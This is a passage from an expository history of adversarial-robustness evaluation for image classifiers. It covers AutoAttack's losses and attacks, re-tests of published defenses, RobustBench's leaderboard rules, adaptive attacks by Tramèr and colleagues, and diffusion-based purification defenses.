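AutoAttack uses a targeted form of the loss, which pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class $t$:

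$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\big)}$$

Averaging the third- and fourth-largest logits in the denominator prevents a similar problem. If the denominator used only the third-largest logit and the target were the third-ranked class, deer in the example, the loss would again be constant.

Croce and Hein ran the untargeted versions on the 43 models to separate the effect of the loss from that of the step size. The table gives the average robust accuracy that remained, in percent. The fixed-step column uses the version of PGD that most often did best, with momentum and a step of $\varepsilon/4$.

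| Loss | PGD with a fixed step | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84 | 54.00 |
| Carlini and Wagner's difference | 50.42 | 49.46 |
| DLR | 50.47 | 48.53 |

The choice of loss clearly mattered more than the switch to Auto-PGD. Auto-PGD lowered average robust accuracy with the cross-entropy loss by less than one point, while replacing cross-entropy with either of the other losses lowered it by four to five and a half. The DLR loss and Carlini and Wagner's loss gave similar averages, but on individual models Carlini and Wagner's was up to 21 points weaker and never more than 5 points stronger.

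### FAB and Square Attack

PGD looks for any adversarial example inside the budget. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, or FAB, which Croce and Hein had introduced in 2019, looks for the smallest change that makes the model wrong. Near the current image it treats the classifier as linear, so that the boundary between the correct class $y$ and another class $l$ becomes a flat plane. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the distance to that plane is

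$$d_l = \frac{|z_l - z_y|}{\lVert \nabla_x z_l - \nabla_x z_y \rVert_1}$$

where the denominator adds up the absolute values of all the entries. If the cat logit is 5, the dog logit is 3 and the denominator is 80, the distance is 0.025, which is inside the usual budget of 0.031. Multiplying the logits by 100 turns this into 200/8,000, the same distance, so FAB is as indifferent to scale as the DLR loss.

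In each iteration, FAB projects both the current image and the original image onto the plane, then moves to a weighted average of the two projections, overshooting slightly to cross the real boundary, which is curved. Including the original image's projection biases the search towards small changes. DeepFool, an older attack that also uses flat planes, lacks this bias and tends to change the image more than necessary. When FAB finds a misclassified image, it records the change if it is the smallest so far, moves 10% of the way back to the original, and continues. AutoAttack counts a success if the smallest change is within the budget. On Pang and colleagues' network, FAB reduced accuracy to 0.3% without rescaling or tuning.

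The original version of FAB needs a gradient for every class in every iteration, which takes far too much computation for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The targeted version considers the boundary with only one chosen class at a time, so it needs a single gradient per iteration.

Square Attack uses no gradients at all. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, designed it as a black-box attack that sees only the model's score for each class. For ℓ∞ it works as follows:

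1. It covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each raised or lowered by the full budget in every colour channel at random.
2. It picks a square at a random position and, for each colour channel, sets all values in the square to the original plus $\varepsilon$ or the original minus $\varepsilon$.
3. It keeps the new image if the gap between the correct class's score and the best wrong score has shrunk, and discards it otherwise.
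4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with smaller and smaller squares until the model is wrong or the queries run out.

In AutoAttack, the first squares cover 80% of the image, or 29×29 pixels on CIFAR-10. This share halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 iterations, so the last squares are 4×4 pixels. Squares work well because the filters in convolutional networks combine neighbouring pixels. On one ImageNet network, the attack needed 73 queries on average, compared with 401 for a version that changed the same number of randomly scattered values with independent signs.

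Square Attack is most useful on models whose gradients mislead PGD. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it on an MNIST network that Mądry's group had trained against ℓ∞ changes, using ℓ2 changes of up to 2.0 instead. PGD with 100 random restarts left the network with 59.8% accuracy, while a single run of Square Attack left it with 16.7%.

### Fixed settings and the per-image worst case

AutoAttack uses the same settings for every model, dataset and norm. In the table, a pass is one forward or backward run of the model.

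| Attack | What it tries to do | Settings | Passes per image, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | raise the cross-entropy loss | 1 run of 100 iterations | 200 |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | push the image towards a chosen wrong class | 9 target classes, 100 iterations each | 1,800 |
| Targeted FAB | find the smallest change that makes the model wrong | 9 target classes, 100 iterations each | 2,700 |
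| Square Attack | shrink the score gap by random search | 1 run of 5,000 queries | 5,000 |

The nine targets are the wrong classes the model scores highest on the original image. CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong classes, so the attacks try them all. Croce and Hein changed the standard version to targeted attacks in August 2020, partly for speed on datasets with many classes and because they work better. On one CIFAR-10 model, untargeted Auto-PGD with the DLR loss and five restarts left 49.40% accuracy, and the targeted version left 37.54%.

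The software runs the attacks in the order of the table and passes on to the next attack only the images that the model still classifies correctly. The final score is the share of images that survive every attack, the per-image worst case that the 2019 checklist recommends. The gain from combining attacks varies a lot. For a CIFAR-10 model by Wang and Zhang, the separate attacks left accuracies of 59.09%, 33.61%, 31.19% and 64.22%, and together they left 29.35%. For a model by Carmon and colleagues, the strongest single attack left 59.54% and all four together left 59.53%, a difference of one image in 10,000.

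The variety matters more than those small gains suggest, because each of the four attacks can fail badly. Croce and Hein compared each attack with the best individual attack on the same model. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy was up to 89 points worse, Square Attack up to 70 and FAB up to 59. Targeted DLR was the most reliable, always less than 12 points behind.

Later researchers have asked whether an evaluation needs all four attacks. In 2025, Melis, Scionis and colleagues, in *Less Is More?*, ran the sequence on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images against four models, three of them robust networks from RobustBench. On one strong adversarially trained network, the attacks had succeeded on 28.6% of images after the cross-entropy attack and 32.2% after targeted DLR. FAB and Square Attack then added no successes but raised the average number of passes per image from about 1,440 to 6,683. The results were almost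 the same on the other two robust networks. On a network with obfuscated gradients, however, Square Attack raised the success rate from 75.6% to 86.5%. The researchers conclude that the extra computation isn't justified for ordinary robust models, which is true, but someone evaluating a new defense usually doesn't know beforehand whether it masks its gradients.

### The re-test of 49 deterministic models

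Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components, 43 trained for ℓ∞ robustness and 6 for ℓ2. They used the full test set for every dataset except ImageNet, where they used 1,000 images. Robust accuracy was lower than reported in the original paper for 48 of the 49 models. It fell by more than 10 points for 13 models, 8 of which lost more than 30. The other 35 whose accuracy fell lost between 0.09 and 9.15 points, and more than half of those lost less than 3.

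The single exception was a CIFAR-10 model by Qin and colleagues, with 52.81% robust accuracy in the paper and 52.84% under AutoAttack, a difference of three images. Qin's group had run a version of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations, or 36,000 gradient steps per image. AutoAttack nearly matched that result with at most 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries per image.

Most of the badly overrated CIFAR-10 models were variants of adversarial training, and for five of them the cross-entropy loss accounts for much of the error:

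| Model | Published | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7 | 71.40 | 37.54 | 36.45 |
| Wang and Zhang, model A | 66.9 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 26.93 |
| Zhang and Wang | 60.6 | 64.42 | 37.29 | 36.64 |
| Wang and Zhang, model B | 58.6 | 59.09 | 33.61 | 29.35 |
| Kim and Wang | 57.23 | 56.64 | 35.93 | 34.22 |

The cross-entropy version of Auto-PGD, used alone, would have made the first four figures look slightly too low and the last one about right. The targeted DLR attack lowered all five by between 20 and 40 points. Across all 49 models, the cross-entropy attack alone gave a lower robust accuracy than published in 21 cases, Square Attack in 17, FAB in 39 and targeted DLR in 45. On MNIST, however, Square Attack gave a lower robust accuracy than published for all nine networks and was the strongest of the four attacks on most of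 them.

A few of the comparisons in the table are inexact, partly because some of the original papers used only part of the test set. Croce and Hein also had to retrain three models from the released code because they had no copy of the originals. Two of these were among the 13 with the largest falls, including an MNIST network that fell from a published 64.25% to 0.00%. Differences between the retrained and original models could have contributed to these falls, though they would hardly explain 64 points. The other 11 large falls were in models that the original researchers had published.

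### Randomized defenses

Croce and Hein changed the standard settings for randomized defenses, which can classify the same image differently from one run to the next. Auto-PGD uses the untargeted losses and follows the average of 20 gradients at each step, as in Expectation over Transformation. Square Attack accepts a new square only if it helps on average over 20 passes. Croce and Hein left out FAB because its examples lie right at the boundary between two classes, where a small random variation can make them fail. They classified each altered image five times and averaged the results.

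Croce and Hein reported nine results for six randomized CIFAR-10 models, three of which they tested at two budgets. All nine were below the published figures, seven by more than 10 points and three by more than 25. The largest fall, from 47.6% to 9.92% at 8/255, was for a model by Grathwohl and colleagues. The published values for that group's models are approximate because Croce and Hein estimated them from the results in the paper. The smallest fall at 8/255 was from 51.48% to 45.56%, for an ensemble by Wang and colleagues.

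Cross-entropy was the best loss against randomized models, although it had often failed on deterministic ones. To beat a randomized model, an attack has to push the image far enough past the decision boundary that the model misclassifies it on most runs. Raising the cross-entropy loss does this because it keeps lowering the model's confidence in the correct class even after the first misclassification.

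### A different order at the top

The order of the models matters more than the exact figures to anyone choosing which idea to build on. Croce and Hein tested 25 CIFAR-10 models at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The table lists the ten with the highest published robust accuracy, plus the adversarially trained network from Mądry's group.

| Model | Published figure | Rank | AutoAttack | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
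| Zhang and Xu | 68.7% | 1 | 36.45% | 17 |
| Wang and Zhang, model A | 66.9% | 2 | 26.93% | 22 |
| Carmon and colleagues | 62.5% | 3 | 59.53% | 1 |
| Zhang and Wang | 60.6% | 4 | 36.64% | 16 |
| Wang and Zhang, model B | 58.6% | 5 | 29.35% | 21 |
| Rice and colleagues | 58% | 6 | 53.42% | 4 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 57.4% | 7 | 54.92% | 3 |
| Kim and Wang | 57.23% | 8 | 34.22% | 19 |
| Alayrac and colleagues | 56.30% | 9 | 56.03% | 2 |
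| Pang and colleagues, with adversarial training | 55.0% | 10 | 43.48% | 11 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04% | 17 | 44.04% | 10 |

In the published figures, Zhang and Xu's model leads the 2018 model from Mądry's group by more than 20 points, and Wang and Zhang's model A leads it by almost 20. After the re-test, they trail it by about 8 and 17 points respectively. Six of the ten leading models fall below this baseline, which rises from 17th place to 10th. The model from Carmon and colleagues, who had added unlabelled images to adversarial training, loses only 3 points and moves from third place to first.

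The five models that fell furthest in the ranking had clean accuracies between 89.98% and 92.82%, compared with 87.14% for the network from Mądry's group. They had therefore appeared to improve robust and clean accuracy at the same time, which would have been a remarkable result. Peer review offered little protection. Conference reviewers had rejected Zhang and Xu's paper and Kim and Wang's, but NeurIPS had accepted Zhang and Wang's, and ICCV, a leading computer-vision conference, had accepted Wang and Zhang's.

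The re-test still supported adversarial training. The strongest CIFAR-10 models all used variations or fine-tuned versions of it, while the defenses that fell to around zero mostly used other methods. The results gave little support to the idea that bigger networks are automatically more robust. A fairly small ResNet-18 reached 43.21%, within a point of the much larger network from Mądry's group.

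### A minimal test

Croce and Hein wanted AutoAttack to become "the minimal test for any new defense", though they did not call it the ultimate attack. They proposed this because it performed well on every model they tried and needed about as much computation as the average evaluation in the original papers. Its figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, and on at least one of the 49 models, by Xiao and colleagues, a longer run of Square Attack alone gave a much lower figure. The survey was incomplete because several research groups did not reply to requests for their models or could not supply them.

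The re-test appears to include the networks from the two public challenges run by Mądry's group, since the published figures for the group's models match the PGD results in the challenge tables. This allows a rough comparison between AutoAttack, a fixed procedure not tuned to either network, and the specialists who entered the challenges. AutoAttack reduced accuracy on the CIFAR-10 network to 44.04%, compared with 44.71% for the best entry by August 2018. On the MNIST network it was slightly weaker, reducing accuracy to 88.50%, compared with 88.00% for the best entry.

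Researchers soon began to use AutoAttack on their own models. Croce and Hein kept adding new defenses to an online list, which they maintained until September 2021. Twelve of the 2020 CIFAR-10 models added after the original re-test have published robust accuracies within 0.1 points of their AutoAttack results, most likely because their developers had run AutoAttack before publishing. Other developers had not run it, or had relied on a weaker attack. A 2020 model by Jin and Rinard had a published robust accuracy of 71.22%, the highest on the CIFAR-10 list, and AutoAttack reduced it to 1.35%.

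## 2020 and 2021: the rules of RobustBench and the objection to a fixed attack

AutoAttack exposed the weakness of Jin and Rinard's model without anyone studying how the defense worked. Some researchers who broke defenses by hand still doubted that a fixed attack could replace their work. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen defenses from recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences. They lowered the accuracy of all thirteen, most of them to about the level of an undefended model, and concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

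The main problem was the choice of attack rather than a lack of effort. According to Tramèr's group, almost no defenses came with an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. But many developers had reused an attack that broke an older defense without adapting it to their own. Tramèr's group needed only to choose better among known techniques. They took defenses that conference reviewers had accepted, usually one for each underlying idea, and reported on every defense they initially selected. The developers of twelve of the thirteen replied and confirmed the results.

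### Two of the thirteen defenses

Xiao and colleagues designed a network whose gradients would mislead an attacker. They replaced the usual ReLU units with k-winners-take-all, a rule that passes on the k largest outputs of a layer and sets the others to zero. If a layer of four units produces 0.90, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.10, and k is 2, the layer passes on 0.90, 0.50, 0 and 0. A tiny change to the image that raises the third unit to 0.51 turns this into 0.90, 0, 0.51 and 0, so the next layer receives quite a different signal. The gradient at the original image does not reflect this jump, because the third unit's output there is a constant zero.

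The loss therefore consists of small plateaus with sudden jumps between them, and Tramèr and colleagues found such jumps even for changes of 0.1% or less. When they ran PGD for 400 steps, ten times as many as Xiao's group had used, it seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. Xiao's group had also tried adversarial examples made on a separately trained copy of the network, which they considered the strongest black-box attack. But two copies trained from different starting weights can work very differently internally, so examples made on one often fail on the other. The group had not tried any black-box attack that queried the defended model itself.

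In the successful attack, Tramèr's group smoothed out the steps. Each iteration estimated the average slope of the loss around the image from 20,000 random perturbations with a standard deviation of 8/255, then followed that slope. After 100 iterations, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with this defense had a robust accuracy of 0.16% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where Xiao's group had claimed 50.0%. The same architecture with adversarial training alone keeps over 40%, so the defense had destroyed most of the robustness from training. The attack needs at least two million passes per image, about 200 times AutoAttack's maximum, so nobody would run it routinely on every model.

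The defense by Yin and colleagues is a more worrying case, because Tramèr's group thought the developers had done everything right and at first expected it to hold. The defense combines an ordinary classifier with ten detectors, one for each CIFAR-10 class. If the classifier labels an image "dog", the dog detector scores it, and the defense rejects the image if the score is too low. An attacker who starts from a picture of a cat must therefore make the classifier label it "dog" and the dog detector give it a high score.

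Yin's group had written an adaptive attack for this purpose. It first fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among the detectors for wrong classes. But the highest score could come from the truck detector when the classifier's label was "dog", and the attack would then use its perturbation budget to raise a score that the defense does not use. Tramèr's group chose the wrong class in advance, pushed the classifier to that class, and raised only that class's detector score. They repeated this for all nine wrong classes with 100 PGD steps each. With the rejection threshold set to wrongly reject 5% of clean images, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

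The mistake was in one term of the loss, and finding it required understanding how the classifier and detectors work together. AutoAttack could not have revealed the mistake, because it cannot be applied directly to a defense that may reject an input.

### Why a fixed attack can always fail

Tramèr and colleagues generalised from their cases with an informal "no-free-lunch" theorem: for any given attack, someone can build a defense that stops it without being robust. For example, rounding an undefended network's logits extremely finely would stop PGD but hardly change the predictions. An attacker who knew about the rounding could remove it.

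AutoAttack would probably still work against this trick, since Square Attack needs only the model's output scores. But AutoAttack's four attacks are public and never change, so a developer can keep modifying a defense until all four do badly. This can happen without bad intent, because developers try many ideas and publish those with high robust accuracy, including any that happen to confuse the four attacks. Tramèr's group had direct evidence that this can happen. Four of their thirteen defenses were also in Croce and Hein's re-test, and on two of those four AutoAttack only partly succeeded, while the hand-made attacks succeeded completely. The group recommended running existing attacks only as a sanity check.

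The weakness of this advice is that it produces no ranking. An adaptive attack depends on the skill and patience of whoever designs it. If two teams attack two defenses, the difference between the scores may only reflect the difference between the teams. In late 2020, RobustBench's maintainers wrote on its website that adaptive evaluations were "great" but "cannot be standardized". They proposed to keep the attack fixed and restrict the models instead. They argued that AutoAttack can accurately estimate the robustness of ordinary networks, and that the leaderboard should therefore admit only these.

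### The three exclusions

RobustBench excludes models whose gradient with respect to the image is generally zero, such as those that round their inputs. Three of AutoAttack's four attacks follow gradients, and Croce and colleagues consider gradient-free attacks weaker overall. An expert could attack these models with BPDA, which replaces the rounding step with a smooth function, but would have to choose a suitable function for each defense. Croce and colleagues knew of no defense based on zero gradients alone that had competitive robustness, so they did not expect the rule to exclude much of value.

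RobustBench also excludes models with random components, because robust accuracy has to be defined differently when labels vary between runs. Tramèr's group found an extreme case in a defense by Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, which misclassified unaltered test images with a probability of 5% to 10%. An attacker could fool it by submitting the same unaltered image repeatedly. If each try independently has a 5% chance of success, at least one of 20 tries succeeds with a probability of about 64%.

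Randomness also makes the gradients noisy. Expectation over Transformation often solves this by averaging, but averaging alone achieved little against a randomized detector by Roth and colleagues, which caught the resulting adversarial examples because their confidence was abnormally high. Tramèr's group also had to change the loss so that the logits of each adversarial example resembled those of an ordinary image from another class. Croce and Hein had re-tested randomized defenses with a modified AutoAttack, but the leaderboard excluded such defenses.

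The remaining exclusion covers models that run an optimization loop whenever they classify an image, as Defense-GAN does when it searches its generator's outputs for a similar image. If the search takes 200 steps, an attack with 100 iterations has to run 20,000 search steps and backpropagate through all of them to get exact gradients. Croce and colleagues describe this as very difficult or extremely demanding computationally, and attackers usually resort to hand-made losses.

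One of the thirteen broken defenses shows how specialised such an attack can become. A detector by Hu and colleagues tests every incoming image with random noise and with PGD. It accepts the image only if the noise leaves the label unchanged and PGD can change the label within a few steps. Tramèr and colleagues first made a high-confidence adversarial example, then moved it back towards the original image by binary search until it passed both tests. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%, and the detector caught none of the altered images.

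According to the README of RobustBench's website, defenses that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without becoming much more robust. The exception is defenses with provable guarantees, some of which depend on randomness. The leaderboard accepts certified models that meet the rules, including one by Zhang and colleagues with a robust accuracy of 32.64%.

### Tracks, entries and columns

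By 2021, RobustBench covered three datasets. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | ℓ2 budget | Common corruptions | Images used for the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.5 | yes | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 0.5 (no entries by 2021) | yes | 10,000 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | none | yes | 5,000 |

The common-corruption tracks have no attacker. They measure average accuracy on images with 15 types of artificial damage, such as fog, at five levels of severity. The rankings were sensitive to details of the set-up. In May 2022, the maintainers removed an unnecessary resizing step from the ImageNet corruption test, and the top two entries swapped places.

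RobustBench set special rules for ImageNet. Attacking all 50,000 validation images would take too long, so Croce and colleagues drew 5,000 at random and published the list. Models may process images at different resolutions, which the maintainers treat as a design choice like the architecture. Because an ℓ∞ budget limits each pixel value separately, they apply the same budget of 4/255 to every model regardless of its resolution. They also fixed the software versions, since the same model's clean accuracy had varied by up to 0.16 points between versions.

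A new entry must obey the three exclusions, have a publicly available paper (a preprint is enough), and come with the trained weights, which the developers may share privately. The maintainers then run AutoAttack themselves. This took 11.8 hours on a single graphics processor for one CIFAR-10 network, and less robust models take less time. AutoAttack's random elements hardly affect the result: in four runs on each of four models, the robust accuracy had a standard deviation of at most 0.018 points. If the developers have run AutoAttack but not yet sent the weights, the maintainers may temporarily list the model as unverified and may remove it later.

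This fixes several faults of the earlier scoreboards. Developers can no longer raise their score by choosing a weak attack or a small sample, and unlike RobustML, RobustBench tests each entry even if no one volunteers to attack it.

For each model, the leaderboard gives the clean accuracy, the robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and a "best known" robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure from AutoAttack or any other evaluation. Anyone can submit a stronger attack on a listed model. In 2021, the leading CIFAR-10 model, by Rebuffi and colleagues, had a robust accuracy of 66.58% under AutoAttack and a best known figure of 66.56%, a difference of two test images. For the next two entries, the differences were one and six images. All three lower figures came from the developers' own evaluations, which added another attack to AutoAttack. The small differences count in AutoAttack's favor, but they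 don't show what an outsider with a hand-made attack might have achieved.

### Xiao's model and the warning flag

None of the three exclusions applies to the k-winners-take-all defense. Its gradients are misleading but generally not zero, it uses no randomness, and it runs no optimization loop. It entered the leaderboard with 18.50% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Its developers had reported 52.4% for the same network, a DenseNet-121.

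Croce and colleagues noticed that Square Attack had lowered the accuracy by more than ten points after the white-box attacks. The 2019 checklist treats such a result as a sign of gradient masking, which Andriushchenko and colleagues point out does not affect Square Attack. Croce's group restarted the attack 30 times instead of running it once, and robust accuracy fell to 7.40%. The table in their appendix lists 7.15%, with no explanation for the difference. Restarts probably help because each new random search is another chance to find a misclassified image on such a jagged loss.

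Even 7% may be too high, since Tramèr's group had reduced a ResNet-18 with the same defense to 0.16% robust accuracy. The networks differ, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

After this case, the maintainers added a warning to AutoAttack. It appears whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the result of the white-box attacks, which on CIFAR-10 means more than 20 images. The leaderboard marks such entries as potentially unreliable, and the maintainers encourage adaptive attacks on them. In 2021, Xiao's model was the only entry with this mark. AutoAttack also warns users when a model appears to fall under one of the three exclusions.

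The flag works when the gradients mislead the white-box attacks but the scores can still guide a random search. If a defense hampers both kinds of attack, Square Attack adds nothing and no warning appears. A missing flag is therefore weaker evidence that an evaluation is reliable than a raised flag is that it is unreliable.

### The Model Zoo

RobustBench also collects trained networks in a library called the Model Zoo, which had more than 80 models by 2021. Published weights often came with their own code, image preprocessing and small variations in architecture, which made comparing models slow. With the library, a researcher can load any model in one or two lines of code if its developers have agreed to share it. In 2021 the files took up about 24 gigabytes, on a storage plan that cost two dollars a month.

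Comparing new attacks across dozens of models is more meaningful because an attack is less likely to win by overfitting to one network. On the public CIFAR-10 challenge by Mądry's group, which uses a single network, the best attack led the second-best by only 0.03 points, and the second led the third by 0.04.

Croce and colleagues also used the collection to look for side effects of robust training. Most of the ℓ∞ models were underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their stated probabilities implied. The average calibration error, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, was 21% for these models and 4% for a normally trained one. Rescaling the outputs removes most of this error. Robustness also varied a lot between classes, with particularly low accuracy on deer.

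A model's robust-accuracy score may be a poor guide to its accuracy under other kinds of change, as an example in the library's README tutorial shows. Croce and colleagues ran four models on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with the heaviest fog. The normally trained network classified 74.4% correctly, while three ℓ∞-robust networks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. However, adversarial training does help on average across all types of corruption.

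### What the exclusions cost

Of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr's group broke, eight could not have been listed on the leaderboard. Five use random noise or random choices when they classify or check an image, one rejects suspicious inputs, one is for speech recognition, and one defends against changes measured in the ℓ0 norm, for which there was no track. The table gives five of the thirteen, all on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

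| Defense | Developers' robust accuracy | After Tramèr and colleagues' attack | Admissible on RobustBench? |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, ResNet-18 | 50.0% | 0.16% | yes |
| Error-correcting codes (an ensemble of networks) | 57% | under 5% | yes |
| Mixup Inference (blends the input with random images) | about 57% | 43.9% | no, random |
| ME-Net (drops random pixels and reconstructs the image), adversarially trained | about 50% | 32% | no, random |
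| Class detectors by Yin and colleagues | 30% | 11% | no, rejects inputs |

These results give little reason to regret the exclusions. Mixup Inference ended within 1.4 points of the 42.5% its underlying network reached without it, and ME-Net ended below adversarial training alone. If RobustBench had ranked them by their developers' figures, or by an attack that could not handle their randomness, it would have repeated the errors of the earlier scoreboards.

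But the two admissible defenses in the table lost even more than the others, so the exclusions do not separate real from apparent robustness. They remove some known causes of failure in AutoAttack, but the rules did not cover k-winners-take-all, which also caused it to fail. At least one excluded idea had some value. When Tramèr's group removed ME-Net's random preprocessing and attacked only the underlying classifier, which had not been trained on adversarial examples, they could not get its accuracy below 10%. Training on masked and reconstructed images had apparently made it slightly robust, which they found remarkable. A researcher developing this idea would have had to give up the randomness to get a rank.

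The maintainers accepted part of the objection. In late 2020, their website claimed that one could estimate robustness accurately without adaptive attacks. The later README says "mostly without adaptive attacks" and describes fixed and adaptive evaluations as complementary. In the 2021 version of their paper, Croce and colleagues thank the conference reviewers for making the discussion of the two more balanced. They also acknowledge that the exclusions could bias the field by discouraging some lines of research, but they prefer a narrower ranking to one that drastically overestimates the robustness of some entries.

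They promised to relax the rules if someone developed a reliable standard evaluation for the excluded models. They also named defenses that adapt to each test image as a possible next step. The library's README still listed all three exclusions in 2026.

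## 2021 to 2026: defenses and attacks that tested the fixed evaluation

From 2020, developers could run AutoAttack on a new idea before publishing it. Many of the new defenses added a step before labeling each test image, such as cleaning the image or adjusting the network. Most of these broke RobustBench's rules against randomness or optimization loops, so the maintainers would not rank them. Their developers often reported AutoAttack scores anyway, and other researchers then checked whether those scores were accurate.

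### Defenses that adapt to each image

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-tested nine adaptive test-time defenses on CIFAR-10 in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. In the table, the underlying model is the same network without the defense's extra step, and the last column shows how much longer the defended version takes to classify an image.

| Defense | What it does to each test image | Claimed | Re-tested | Underlying model | Slowdown |
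|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | passes its features through a differential equation designed to be stable | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Chen and colleagues (at 2/255) | adds corrections to the network's activations | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Wu and colleagues | changes it to lower the model's confidence in every class | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Alfarra and colleagues | changes it to raise the confidence in the predicted class | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
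| Shi and colleagues | changes it until two altered copies get similar outputs | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Qian and colleagues | takes one learned gradient step on it | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Hwang and colleagues | changes it until a detector finds it less suspicious | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Mao and colleagues | restores structure that an attack is thought to disturb | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
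| Yoon and colleagues | adds noise and removes it with a generative model | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

All nine claims of robustness were too high. Four of the defenses (Kang, Wu, Hwang and Mao) made an already robust network slightly less robust, and Alfarra's had no effect. The other four improved networks that had little or no robustness, but the best of them reached only 33.7%, well below the 44% of the 2018 adversarially trained network from Mądry's group.

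Two of the overestimates arose because AutoAttack returns the original image when its attack fails or when the model already misclassifies that image. This is fine for scoring only the attacked model, but Kang's and Mao's groups also ran AutoAttack on the underlying network and fed the resulting images to the full defense. Because the underlying network was already robust, most of those images were unmodified, and the defense classified many of them correctly.

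Croce and colleagues repeated this test on 1,000 images with Auto-PGD and kept the altered image with the highest loss even if it had not fooled the underlying network. The robust accuracy of Kang's defense fell from 60.9% to 52.2%. Mao's group had a clue that something was wrong, since their defense had a robust accuracy of 67.79% against AutoAttack but 63.83% against a single attack by Carlini and Wagner.

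AutoAttack would have overestimated the robustness of Alfarra's defense even when used properly. The defense takes the network's first guess, say "cat", changes the image to make the network more confident in "cat", and classifies the result. Apart from rare rounding errors, the label stays the same, so every adversarial example for the underlying network also works against the defense. But confidence becomes so high almost everywhere that small changes to the image hardly affect it. This leaves PGD without a useful gradient and Square Attack without useful scores, so RobustBench's warning flag is unreliable too. Croce's group instead used RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label. After 10,000 queries, both the defense and the underlying network had 66.6% robust accuracy.

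Other developers gave up too early on attacking their own defenses. Chen's group argued that an adaptive attack on their defense was infeasible because gradients through its optimization loop were hard to compute. Croce's group let the loop finish, treated the resulting corrections as constants, and followed the gradient of the final pass through the network. Although this gradient is only approximate, following it reduced robust accuracy on Croce's group's reconstruction of the model from 34.5% to 9.5% with the same 20-step PGD, and to 5.6% with Auto-PGD. Shi's defense repeatedly changes the image before classifying it, and the successful attack averaged the gradients at all the intermediate images to push the whole sequence towards a wrong label.

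The most effective attack differed from defense to defense, although its parts all came from earlier papers. Tramèr and colleagues had found the same in 2020. Croce, a co-designer of AutoAttack, and his co-researchers now recommended that developers of such defenses always try to build adaptive attacks.

### Purification with diffusion models

The most prominent test-time defenses of these years used diffusion models, which are image generators that learn to remove noise step by step. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues published in 2022, adds noise to the incoming image, has a diffusion model remove it, and then has an ordinary classifier label the result. The noise must be strong enough to drown out the attacker's small changes without destroying the picture. The idea is attractive because neither model has to see an adversarial example during training.

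Nie and colleagues did attack their complete defense. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), they reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, far above any adversarially trained model at the time. Computing exact gradients through dozens of denoising steps needs more memory than a graphics processor usually has, so they used the adjoint method, which reconstructs the intermediate images with a numerical solver instead of storing them. The resulting gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the solver's.

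Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced it with a shortcut they call a surrogate process. A diffusion model can remove the same total amount of noise in many small steps or a few large ones, so the attacker computes gradients through a short version of the purification, perhaps with 10 steps instead of 100, and uses the resulting image against the full version. This is the gradient of a slightly different defense, but ordinary backpropagation can compute it accurately.

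The table shows how the attack affects DiffPure's score at 8/255. EOT averages gradients over several random runs.

| Attack | How it gets gradients | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | pretends that purification leaves the image unchanged | 81.45% |
| PGD with EOT | adjoint method | 74.38% |
| AutoAttack, developers' evaluation | adjoint method | 70.64% |
| AutoAttack | surrogate process | 63.60% |
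| PGD with EOT | surrogate process | 46.84% |

Better gradients alone lowered the robust accuracy measured with PGD by more than 27 points. With the same gradients, AutoAttack still overstated robustness by almost 17 points compared with PGD. A likely reason is that AutoAttack doesn't try to make a misclassification more confident once it has found one, as Croce and colleagues had noted. PGD keeps raising the loss, which helps against randomized defenses.

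Other purification defenses fared worse. GDMP, another diffusion method, fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06%, and DISCO, which restores the image with a different kind of model, fell from 47.18% to 0.00%. Lee and Kim also reduced the robust accuracy of the defense by Yoon and colleagues from the previous table to 33.48%, close to the 33.7% Croce's group had found, while AutoAttack left it at 59.53%.

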